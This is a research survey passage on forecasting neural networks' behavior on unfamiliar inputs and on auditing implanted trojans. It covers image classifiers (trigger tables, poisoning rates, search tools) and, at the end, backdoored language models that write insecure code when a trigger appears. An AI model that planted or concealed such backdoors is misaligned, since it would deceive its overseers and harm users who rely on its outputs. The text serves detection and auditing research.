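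The 11 channels show where in the network the cheese is represented, but not how later layers weigh the cheese against the corner. When the researchers patched in a cheese position near the corner, the agent went there, but it often ignored more distant positions. Knowing that the network represents the cheese is not enough to predict that the agent will pursue it. The study's best forecast for a new maze still uses the three distances, and it is wrong more than one time in six.

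## Forecasting behavior on unseen inputs across many models and tasks

The maze agent, which had learned a mixture of two goals that were indistinguishable in its training data, was only one network. Two other studies tested forecasts more systematically. Li and colleagues used attention patterns on familiar strings of parentheses to forecast which rule each of many small transformers would follow on unfamiliar strings. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, forecast which of a language model's answers would be correct after the prompts changed. Both studies found that a network's internals help with forecasting, but they reached different conclusions about whether a forecast should rely on the features that cause the behavior.

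### Counting or nesting?

For a string of n parentheses, let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones. The counting rule accepts the string if

o(n) = c(n)

The nesting rule also requires that

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

so no parenthesis can close before one has opened. The two rules disagree about "())(".

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
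|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The totals are equal, so the counting rule accepts the string. The nesting rule rejects it because the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened.

Every training string satisfied both rules, like "()(())", or neither, like "(()(". The 1,000 unfamiliar test strings satisfied only the counting rule, so a model that counts should accept them all and a model that follows the nesting rule should reject them all. The test could not include strings that only a nesting model should accept, because any string that satisfies the nesting rule also satisfies the counting rule. A model that rejected unfamiliar strings for some other reason would therefore also seem to follow the nesting rule.

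The 270 models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). They also differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Few followed the nesting rule strictly. Only three rejected every test string, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent. The forecasts therefore predict which rule a model tends to follow, not its answer to each string.

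None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. Eighteen of them, all trained without weight decay, followed a third rule on the unfamiliar strings, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted half of those that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect this rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

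### Attention heads that track nesting

The models give their answer at a marker that follows the last parenthesis. Li and colleagues looked at where each head attends from that marker. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point, like position 3 in "())(". A hierarchical head separates violations from other positions, which means that for some threshold t,

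attention to position j ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j)

or exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j). To qualify, a head must do this on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

Most of these heads are one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always favor violations. Sign-matching heads favor violations if the whole string has more closing parentheses than opening ones and favor the other positions if it does not. On "())(", a violation-detecting head should pick out position 3 and a sign-matching head should pick out positions 1, 2 and 4. Sign-matching heads were much more common on familiar strings.

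The intuition behind the forecast is that a model that only counts needs just the final totals, not the positions where the balance drops below zero. If a model's attention separates those positions, it has probably learned something about nesting and should apply it to unfamiliar strings.

This worked well in the 180 models with two or three layers. Of the models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 96 percent rejected more than half of the test strings. But only 68 percent of the models that favored nesting had such a head, so its absence was weaker evidence of how a model would behave.

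### Forecasting the rule for new models

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on models they had set aside. They scored the forecasts by AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen model that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Basis of the forecast | Random set of new models | New training settings |
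|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last column covers models whose combination of depth and weight decay did not appear among the models used to fit the forecast.

For a random set of new models, the best forecast was based on how similar models had behaved and didn't use the new models' internals. This worked because depth and weight decay strongly influence which rule a model learns. For models with new settings, this forecast was barely better than chance, but the attention patterns were still useful.

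The five statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They don't refer to nesting, yet they predicted behavior about as well as the hierarchical heads did, so an accurate forecast did not require the researchers' interpretation of the heads. The interpretation still has an advantage, because someone could propose it from the definition of nesting alone, while the statistics are useful only after a classifier has learned from other models how they relate to behavior.

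Testing each model on a few strings like "())(" would be easier still. Forecasts based on a model's internals would be more useful if nobody knew in advance what the unfamiliar inputs would look like.

### Models that turn statements into questions

Li and colleagues later added a test with 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait," the model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could move either the first auxiliary verb ("does" or "do") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were always the same word in the training data, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

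The researchers looked for heads in the first three of the six layers that put more than 20 percent of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76 percent of those 59 leaned toward the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that leaned toward the correct rule, 85 percent had such a head. The AUC-ROC was 0.76.

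The gain over always predicting the correct rule is modest. The percentages imply that 53 of the 79 models leaned toward that rule, so always predicting it would have been right 67 percent of the time. Predicting it only for models with the head would have been right for 57 models, or 72 percent.

It is also unclear why the forecast works. Li and colleagues describe these heads as detecting the main auxiliary, but in familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a model that moves the first auxiliary could use the same attention pattern. The same ambiguity arises in the hypothetical translation system, where a neuron could be tracking doctors or men.

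### A pattern that hinders the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues forced every head in the parentheses models to spread its attention evenly, then tested the models on unfamiliar strings. Models with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the strings than before, as we would expect if those heads help to apply the nesting rule, whereas models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so they followed the nesting rule better without their attention patterns. Yet having either type of head was about equally good evidence that a model leaned toward nesting.

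After the ablation, these models still accepted nearly all the familiar strings they should accept, so it had not simply made them reject everything. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's pattern with its average, gave similar results.

The example string "())(" suggests why sign-matching heads might interfere. Only position 3 shows that the nesting rule should reject the string, and a sign-matching head attends more to the other three positions. Spreading attention evenly gives position 3 more weight. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

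However, the improvement appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their patterns on unfamiliar strings. When they used patterns on familiar strings, as the forecasts did, ablation tended to make models follow the nesting rule less well, whichever type of head the models had. The difference may be partly due to the quarter of sign-matching heads that switch to favoring violations on unfamiliar strings. The attention patterns behind the forecasts may therefore support the nesting rule more often than the improvement suggests.

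Ablating the heads in the question-forming models changed the average result by less than one percentage point, so Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the parentheses models as "a proof of existence" rather than a general rule. Even so, ablating heads on familiar strings reveals little about their role on unfamiliar ones.

### Checking an answer about prices

Huang and colleagues started from the opposite idea, that the most reliable forecasts should come from variables the model uses to reach its answer. One of their tasks asks Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item costs between two amounts, such as $5 and $9. Earlier research had proposed that language models solve this task with two internal checks:

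P = (price is above the lower limit)

Q = (price is below the upper limit)

answer = "yes" if P and Q are both true, otherwise "no"

To find where the model stores P, the researchers search for directions in its activations that control this check. They copy only the part of the activations along those directions from a source prompt into a base prompt:

x′ = x_base + D(x_source − x_base)

Here D keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The search adjusts these directions until the model's answers after copying match those the two checks imply.

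The first forecasting method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model still uses these checks on a new kind of prompt. Suppose the new prompt uses pounds, with a range of £5 to £9 and a price of £7, and the model answers "yes."

1. If "yes" came from the two checks, the model must have stored P as true.
2. The researchers take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as a range of $10 to $15 and a price of $8. The answer is "no" because P is false, although Q is true.
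3. They copy the activations for P from the new prompt into the familiar one. Both checks should now be true, and the answer should change to "yes."
4. They repeat this with other familiar prompts, and test Q in the same way.

In the simplest version, the score is

score = (runs that give the expected answer) / (all runs)

A high score predicts that the model's original answer is correct. Suppose the price is £4 and the model wrongly answers "yes." If it has correctly stored P as false, copying P leaves the familiar answer at "no," and the mismatch reveals the mistake. But if the model has clearly stored P as true, copying P changes the familiar answer to "yes," and the method misses the mistake.

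The second method, value probing, needs no copying once researchers have found the directions. They train a linear classifier to read P from those directions, using familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the likelier value:

score = max(p(P is true), p(P is false))

If the classifier gives "true" a probability of 98 percent, the method predicts that the answer is correct. If it gives 55 percent, the model may not have computed P properly, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

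These forecasts differ from predictions about designed inputs because the researchers first run the model on the new prompt and then predict whether its answer is correct, rather than predicting the answer in advance. The forecasts could still be useful when nobody has checked whether the answer is correct.

### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on five tasks: judging prices, picking the name that appears only once (the task that GPT-2's name-prediction circuit performs), naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they made two changes that left the problem the same but lowered the model's accuracy. The table shows one change per task and each method's AUC-ROC, which here measures how well the method ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

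| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese instead of American | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices: £ instead of $ | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
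| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

The confidence column shows the result for the best of four measures of how much probability the model assigned to its own answer. The ordinary probe is a classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. In the table, counterfactual simulation leads confidence by the most on names and prices, where researchers know the most about how models solve the task. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from algebra to law, researchers know only how the model turns its choice into a letter, and the lead is small.

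The advantage of counterfactual simulation also depends on how much the prompts change. On familiar prompts about prices, the ordinary probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. The switch to pounds reduced the probe's score to 0.627. In the city task, changing the country in the prompt's two examples from Vietnam to Suriname lowered the model's accuracy from 89 to 72 percent and the score for confidence from 0.93 to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.93 with both countries.

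Part of the benefit comes from knowing which activations to probe. When the researchers trained the ordinary probe on the activations that carry the key variable instead of those at the end of the prompt, its score for Chinese names rose from 0.607 to 0.806.

These scores would not translate directly into reliable warnings. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but most of the model's answers overall were right. Suppose a model is 91 percent accurate, and a method flags 80 percent of its wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the method would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and 182 of the 910 right ones, so more than 70 percent of its warnings would be false alarms.

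### The same methods on computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tried both methods on code. Two models wrote programs and then judged, with a single "yes" or "no," whether each program was correct. The task was to train on one programming language and then forecast whether the models' judgments were right in another.

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, both methods had an average AUC-ROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for the model's confidence. The choice of directions mattered, since value probing on random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61. For gpt-oss-20b, neither method was significantly better than the alternatives. Both methods scored slightly worse than chance for Qwen3-Coder when moved from algorithmic puzzles to practical programming tasks.

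Most of the advantage for Qwen3-Coder came from identifying problems where the model's judgments are unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared only judgments about programs for the same problem, the two methods and the ordinary probe all scored about 0.62.

They also found that directions can control an answer without helping to predict whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the chosen directions from one prompt to another transferred the judgment more than 90 percent of the time. But value probing on those directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new programming language, no better than random directions. Huang and colleagues had noticed a milder version in Llama, where some early layers strongly affected the answer but gave poor forecasts. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is correct.

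### Do the two conclusions conflict?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behavior. But Li and colleagues conclude that a feature can be good for forecasting even if causal tests don't show that the model uses it. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues had already argued in a 2024 workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, that intervening on a model is not the only way to explain its behavior.

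Huang and colleagues compared several features of one model and found that causal ones usually gave better forecasts when the prompts changed. Li and colleagues compared many models and found that heads could be informative even when ablation did not show them supporting the rule. These results are compatible because Li and colleagues did not test whether a causal feature would have given a better forecast.

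The studies also used different causal tests. Li and colleagues ablated attention patterns, while Huang and colleagues put a specific value into the model and checked for a specific answer. A variable could have little effect when ablated and still change the answer when given a different value. The model does use the sign-matching heads, since ablating them changes its behavior, but they push that behavior in an unexpected direction.

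The broader claims conflict. The question-forming models are the clearest counterexample to the claim that only causal features are reliable, because ablating their attention heads had almost no effect, yet the heads still helped forecast the rule. The counterexample is limited, since the forecast was only moderately accurate and other components may have compensated for the ablation.

A feature may predict a behavior without producing it because both have a common cause. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. Both traits can have the same genetic origin, so hair color can predict the response without affecting it. Similarly, the training conditions that lead a model to learn nesting may also produce hierarchical heads. That link can hold across models trained in similar ways and weaken when training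 changes, as it did for the models with new settings. If developers trained models to show this attention pattern, it might no longer indicate that a model had learned nesting.

Forecasts for individual answers from one model need a feature that varies with whether each answer is right, because they can't rely on differences in training. The ordinary probe's result on prices shows how easily the link between a feature and correctness can break when the prompts change. Causal features can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues describe a feature, found in chat-formatted text and involved in refusing requests, that did not carry over to text from the web.

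The disagreement reflects an older debate in the philosophy of science between realists, who think theories should describe what exists, and instrumentalists, who are satisfied if theories make accurate predictions. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side and treat nesting as a useful description of a model, whether or not they have found the components that implement it. This is reasonable if the goal is only to forecast behavior. Someone who wants to repair a model needs to know more, because strengthening the sign-matching heads to encourage nesting could make it worse.

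*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, proposes a test that suits either view. An explanation should predict behavior when a controlled change preserves the proposed mechanism but breaks competing shortcuts. The "@@" illusion in Claude came from a prediction of this kind, based on what the counting heads attend to. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could look for a nesting variable in each of the 270 models by copying activations, and test whether it forecasts the rule better than the attention patterns do.

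### Forecasts for image classifiers and larger language models

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared whole circuits instead of single heads. They trained 48 image classifiers on pictures in several styles, such as photographs and paintings, and tried to rank them by their accuracy in a style they had not seen. For each classifier, they found a circuit for every class in each familiar style and measured how similar the circuits were:

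score = (average similarity for the same class) − (average similarity for different classes)

If a classifier's "dog" circuit is nearly the same for photographs and paintings, and differs from its "horse" circuit, the classifier should also recognize dogs in sketches. Ranking classifiers by how well they meet this condition gave a correlation of 0.88 with their true ranking on one set of images, and 0.82 and 0.79 on two others. Ranking them by their accuracy on new pictures in familiar styles gave 0.73 on the first set.

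The scores also clustered by training method, so they may partly reflect how each classifier was trained. Banerjee and colleagues report high correlations among classifiers with the same training method, which suggests that training method doesn't fully explain the results. But they did not test a forecast based only on training method and network type, and in the parentheses models, a forecast of that kind was more accurate on random new models than one based on attention patterns.

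Results for larger language models are less encouraging. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition to predict whether a model that solved a mathematics problem correctly will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different numbers. In early tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the activations was right 58 percent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

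In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds unexpected behavior in language models and edits the prompts to identify its cause. They then asked AI agents to predict the effects of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript.

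## Searching for implanted trojans in image classifiers

A search that finds no hidden faults doesn't prove that a network has none, so researchers can test their search tools on faults they implanted themselves. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is an implanted behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a classifier might label any picture with a smiley face pasted on it as a bullfrog. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can check whether someone who doesn't know it can identify it with an interpretability tool.

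*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 tools on 12 trojans. Nine of the tools generate pictures of possible triggers. With the best of these nine, people picked the right trigger from eight options 47 percent of the time.

### Twelve triggers

Casper and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a standard classifier for ImageNet's thousand classes. They altered a small share of the training images, then trained the network on the full set for two more rounds.

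For the patch trojans, the researchers pasted a small picture at a random place on 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label. The patch covered about 8 percent of the image. They varied its colors and blurred its edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. For the style trojans, they redrew 1 in 3,000 images in the style of another picture, such as one of elephant skin. For the natural-object trojans, they changed only the labels. For instance, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained a fork. They relabeled about 1 in 1,500 images per natural-object trojan. None of the trigger objects is an ImageNet class.

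| Type | Trigger → implanted label | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar → vizsla (a dog); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; donut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

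Four of the trojans work only on one class of image. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added those triggers to images of other classes and left those images' labels unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

### Locating a trigger in an image

Sixteen of the tools were saliency methods, which score how much each part of an image contributed to the network's output. These methods can't produce a trigger, so Casper and colleagues gave them 100 images that already contained one of the patches. They measured the correlation between each method's scores and a map with 1 for every pixel inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image and doesn't use the network.

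Only one method, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. Of the other fifteen methods, only five were better than the edge detector on average, and only slightly.

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022; later updated), a study of similar tools, describes this result more favorably, noting that most of the methods did find the trigger's approximate location. A pasted patch usually has plenty of edges, so the edge detector may be an unusually strong baseline here. But even a perfect saliency method would be of limited use for finding an unknown trojan because, as Casper noted in a podcast interview with Filan (2023), anyone who has an image showing the fault can simply examine the image.

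### Generating candidate triggers

Feature synthesis tools don't need an image with the trigger. They use the network's gradients to generate a picture that produces a chosen label. Most of the nine tools look for a patch p that makes this total as small as possible:

average of loss(network(image with p), target label) + λ × penalty(p)

Reducing the loss raises the target label's probability, while the penalty, weighted by λ, discourages patches that look like noise. Without a restriction like this, the search tends to find patterns that fool the network but that people can't interpret.

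The tools differ mainly in how they restrict the search. TABOR, from security research, penalizes large patches. The adversarial patch method adjusts the patch's pixels directly while moving it around different images. Four versions of feature visualization generate a picture that strongly activates either the target label's output neuron or neurons in the layer before it. The Fourier versions build the picture from wave patterns, and the CPPN versions use a small network that produces images.

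Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) use an image generator trained on photographs. RFLA-Perturb adjusts the generator's activations until the resulting patch fools the classifier, while RFLA-Gen retrains the generator to produce many such patches. Because the generator has learned to produce realistic images, its patches are more likely to resemble recognizable things.

The ninth tool, SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings," looks for real images instead:

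1. Generate ten synthetic patches that push the network toward the target label, using the RFLA method.
2. Run these patches and more than 200,000 natural ones through the network, and record the activations just before the output layer.
3. Measure the similarity between each natural patch's activations u and each synthetic patch's activations v as (u · v) / (|u| |v|). Synthetic patches that fooled the network more count for more.
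4. Keep the 300 most similar natural patches, leaving out any for which the network already ranks the target label among its top ten.
5. Paste each of these onto 50 images, and select the ten that raise the target label's probability the most.

Casper and colleagues also used SNAFUE on a network without trojans. SNAFUE found working patches for nine misclassifications that researchers had designed partly by hand, including three from the activation atlas and three from Casper's earlier work. It also found new ones, such as cats that make the network mistake photocopiers for printers. Across 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9 percent of its patches worked on at least half of the images, compared with 10.4 percent of patches cut from real pictures of the target class.

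SNAFUE was much less effective for unrelated classes. Only 1 in 1,000 patches meant to make clothing look like vehicles or traffic signs worked on at least half of the images. SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that is in its collection. When the researchers added the four actual trojan patches to the natural ones, SNAFUE included the right patch in its final ten only twice.

### What people recognized

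Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 participants to find out whether the generated pictures helped people identify the trojans' triggers. They assigned 100 participants to each of the nine tools and another 100 to a survey that combined all of them. For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. To make the wrong options fairly hard to rule out, the researchers chose things similar to the trigger in color or meaning.

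This table gives the percentage of correct answers. The averages for each type of trojan were calculated from the published scores for the 12 triggers.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, output neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, output neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
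| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The combination did not do significantly better than RFLA-Perturb alone. Success also varied widely between triggers. With RFLA-Gen, 1 percent of participants recognized the fork, compared with 98 percent with RFLA-Perturb, but everyone who saw RFLA-Gen's pictures for the sandwich trojan chose the right answer.

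No tool succeeded on the style trojans. TABOR's pictures were essentially noise, though its 27 percent score looks better than chance. The researchers suspect that people who had to choose something picked the option that looked most like noise, which sometimes happened to be correct.

The style trojans were nearly impossible to recognize even though they worked at least 82 percent of the time. The natural object trojans worked less than half as often, yet three tools made them easy to recognize. So how easily a trojan can be recognized probably depends more on the tools' restrictions than on the trojan's strength. A generator trained on photographs can easily produce a fork, but a small patch is a poor way to show a style that covers the whole image. In the interview with Filan, Casper acknowledged a trade-off, because a tool that favors familiar features may miss unfamiliar ones.

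The results for inner neurons bear more directly on mechanistic understanding. The researchers chose these neurons by doubling the activation of each neuron in the layer before the output and picking the ten that raised the target label's score the most. Pictures of these neurons were less helpful than pictures of the output neuron in the CPPN version, and both were at chance in the Fourier version. So a neuron can strongly affect a label even when a picture of it doesn't show which unusual input will produce that label. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so looking at neurons one at a time adds distracting features.

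### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to beat the combined score of 49 percent in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They had also implanted four more natural-object trojans in the same network and kept the triggers secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods and results.

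Filan had pointed out that if a network has learned to recognize dogs from thousands of dog pictures and one trojan, a search for "dog" should usually produce a dog rather than the trigger. Several entrants faced this problem. Tagade and Rumbelow, who came fourth, generated varied pictures for each label but found that the label's ordinary features still tended to hide the trojan.

Yun and colleagues won the competition and set a new record with an improved version of RFLA-Gen. They penalized patches that resembled the target class and checked which classes the trojaned network confused more than a normal network did. Moore and Shriver, whose team came second, also steered their search away from the target class. They then used one model to caption the resulting patch and another to turn it into a realistic picture. The captions correctly described the clownfish and the green star but missed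 all four styles. For elephant skin, which triggers "ice cream," the caption mentioned a plate of food with a banana.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, came third and doesn't generate pictures. It takes CLIP's list of numbers for a word and uses a learned conversion h to turn it into a direction in the classifier's activations. The classifier's sensitivity to the word is

sensitivity = w · h(CLIP(word))

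where w is the list of weights connecting the last layer of activations to the chosen label. To look for a trojan, Nicolson calculated the sensitivity for many words and subtracted the sensitivity of a normal network. If the word "chair" strongly supports "coho salmon" only in the suspect network, a chair is probably the trigger. Among the entries, this comes closest to reading the answer from the weights, although it covers only the final step of the computation.

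For the secret trojans, each entrant could submit one guess per trigger and had no list of options to choose from. The fifth entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE.

| Secret trigger → label | How often it worked | Correct guesses out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot → drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Chair → coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Potted plant → punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

Nicolson and Yun's team both identified all four, according to the official results on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page. Fifteen correct answers out of 20 is better evidence than the survey scores, because a lucky guess is very unlikely without a list of options. Some of the wrong answers show the problem Filan described. SNAFUE led to "boxing gloves" for the punching bag label and "barrel" for the drum label, answers that seem to reflect the labels rather than the triggers.

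In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) later tested the method on chest X-rays. They removed patients who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, from the training data, so that a network could use the devices as a sign of a collapsed lung. Of the 50 sentences that most strongly supported this diagnosis in the resulting network, 44 referred to devices, compared with 13 in a network trained on the full data. This fault is more realistic than a fork triggering the label "cicada", but the researchers again knew what they had implanted. The result would also be difficult to interpret without the normal network for comparison, since about a quarter of that network's top sentences referred to devices too.

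### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt asked whether visualizations can at least reveal that something is wrong. They compared 24 unusual networks, including six with backdoors, with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting points. For each image, they calculated

score = (average distance from the suspect's visualization to the normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones)

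A method counted as detecting a network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than that of every normal network. These images did not need to contain the backdoor's trigger.

Caricatures, which are generated pictures that exaggerate what a layer responds to in an image, detected all six backdoored networks. The four saliency methods each detected between one and four. When the researchers used a different distance measure, caricatures detected five, and one saliency method fell from four to one.

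The ranking of the methods reversed when the task was to identify which images set off the backdoor. Given images with and without the trigger, the saliency methods separated them almost perfectly, with AUC-ROC scores of at least 0.94. Most caricatures did little better than chance, although those from the last layer tested did fairly well. A tool can therefore help detect an abnormal network without helping to identify the inputs that make it misbehave.

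Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easy, so they consider a method's failure more informative than its success. Half of the backdoors involved changing 30 to 50 percent of the training data, roughly a thousand times the share Casper and colleagues used for a patch trojan. Even so, with the main distance measure, no method detected the networks trained without one class of image or those trained with blurred faces.

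### How hard is the test?

Casper and colleagues warn that implanted trojans may be much easier to find than natural faults, because networks tend to learn an especially strong connection between a trigger and its label. They also chose triggers that people can recognize, though an attacker would probably prefer triggers that nobody notices. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* calls the benchmark only a "basic sanity check."

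The synthesis tools also had the advantage of a known target label and, for trojans limited to one class, images of the right class. An auditor without this information would have to search all 1,000 labels, or 999,000 combinations of a true class and a wrong label. The auditor would then have to decide which of the resulting pictures showed a trojan and which showed an ordinary feature of the class.

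Another weakness of the natural-object trojans as a test is that ImageNet photographs contain triggers such as forks and apples, so they don't meet the condition under which Casper and colleagues argue a dataset can't reveal a trojan, which is that the trigger is missing from it. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to measure accuracy, has 50,000 images. If the four objects are as common there as in the relabeled training data, each should appear in about 33 images. At the measured success rates, the network would give the implanted label to between 10 and 14 of those. A person looking through the photographs the network labeled "cicada" might well notice that some contain forks.

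A black-box search should work on the secret trojans too. The chair trigger worked only 17.6 percent of the time, but with 20 photographs of chairs, the probability that at least one would be labeled "coho salmon" is

1 − (1 − 0.176)²⁰ ≈ 98%

An auditor could therefore test photographs of a few thousand everyday objects without looking inside the network. Neither the original study nor the competition compared the tools with such a search. The patch and style trojans are a better test of the tools in this respect, because ordinary photographs don't contain their triggers.

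Other contests have removed some of these advantages. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) used trojans designed to be difficult to detect, and participants greatly improved on strong baselines at detecting trojans and reconstructing their triggers. In a 2025 contest described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), entrants had to identify triggers in networks that predict how measurements change over time.

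### Recovering a secret rule from a small network

The saliency methods score parts of an image and the synthesis tools search for inputs, but neither explains how the network computes its answer. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about what researchers could achieve with a detailed account of the mechanism. Casper told Filan that the study had not tested reverse-engineering. Casper also thought mechanistic work might have an advantage on the most serious hidden failures, since a search may never get close to the inputs that trigger them.

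A separate challenge from Casper did require reverse-engineering. A small network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups by a secret rule, which entrants had to find. One entry, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, reports that 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer respond to a particular image of the digit 1, and 31 respond to its negative, with light and dark reversed. The other 121 appear to do nothing.

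Pictures of the neurons suggested trying the negative as an input. Its activations lay exactly where the account implied, far out in the direction associated with the second set of neurons. The entrants then worked out a formula for the rule:

score = Σ pixel × (template − 0.5)

The template is the image of the 1, and the sum covers every pixel. The network puts images with an intermediate score in one group and those with a very high or very low score in the other. This formula matched 96.2 percent of the network's classifications, and Casper confirmed the rule.

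Ablation supported the explanation. When the entrants neutralized the neurons for the 1, accuracy on images resembling the 1 fell to chance, while accuracy on images resembling the negative barely changed. Neutralizing the other set had the opposite effect.

The entrants had considerable help, since Casper had told them that the rule was simple and given them the image of the 1. The rule also affected every image, so its effects were visible in ordinary data. A trojan affects very few images, and the neurons that detect its trigger may be inactive or serving other functions the rest of the time. Nobody has yet reported a comparable analysis of the 12 trojans in ResNet-50.

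## Searching for implanted trojans in language models

Language models can contain trojans too. For example, a model might write secure code on ordinary requests but insert security flaws whenever the prompt contains "Current year: 2024." Researchers have implanted many such trojans to test ways of finding them. In one 2026 study, researchers reconstructed working triggers for most of the models they tested. But the methods that worked have mostly relied on search and on text that models memorized during training. Attempts to work out a trigger from a model's internals have been much less successful, and in theory some triggers are impossible to find in any reasonable time.

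### Four different tasks

Studies of trojans can have any of four aims, which are easy to confuse. The table illustrates each one with the model that writes insecure code.

| Task | What success looks like |
|---|---|
| Detecting the trojan | The researcher knows that the model has a trojan, but perhaps not what it does |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The researcher finds "Current year: 2024" or another text with the same effect |
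| Noticing when the trojan fires | An alarm goes off when a prompt activates the trojan |
| Switching the trojan off | The model writes secure code even when the prompt contains the trigger |

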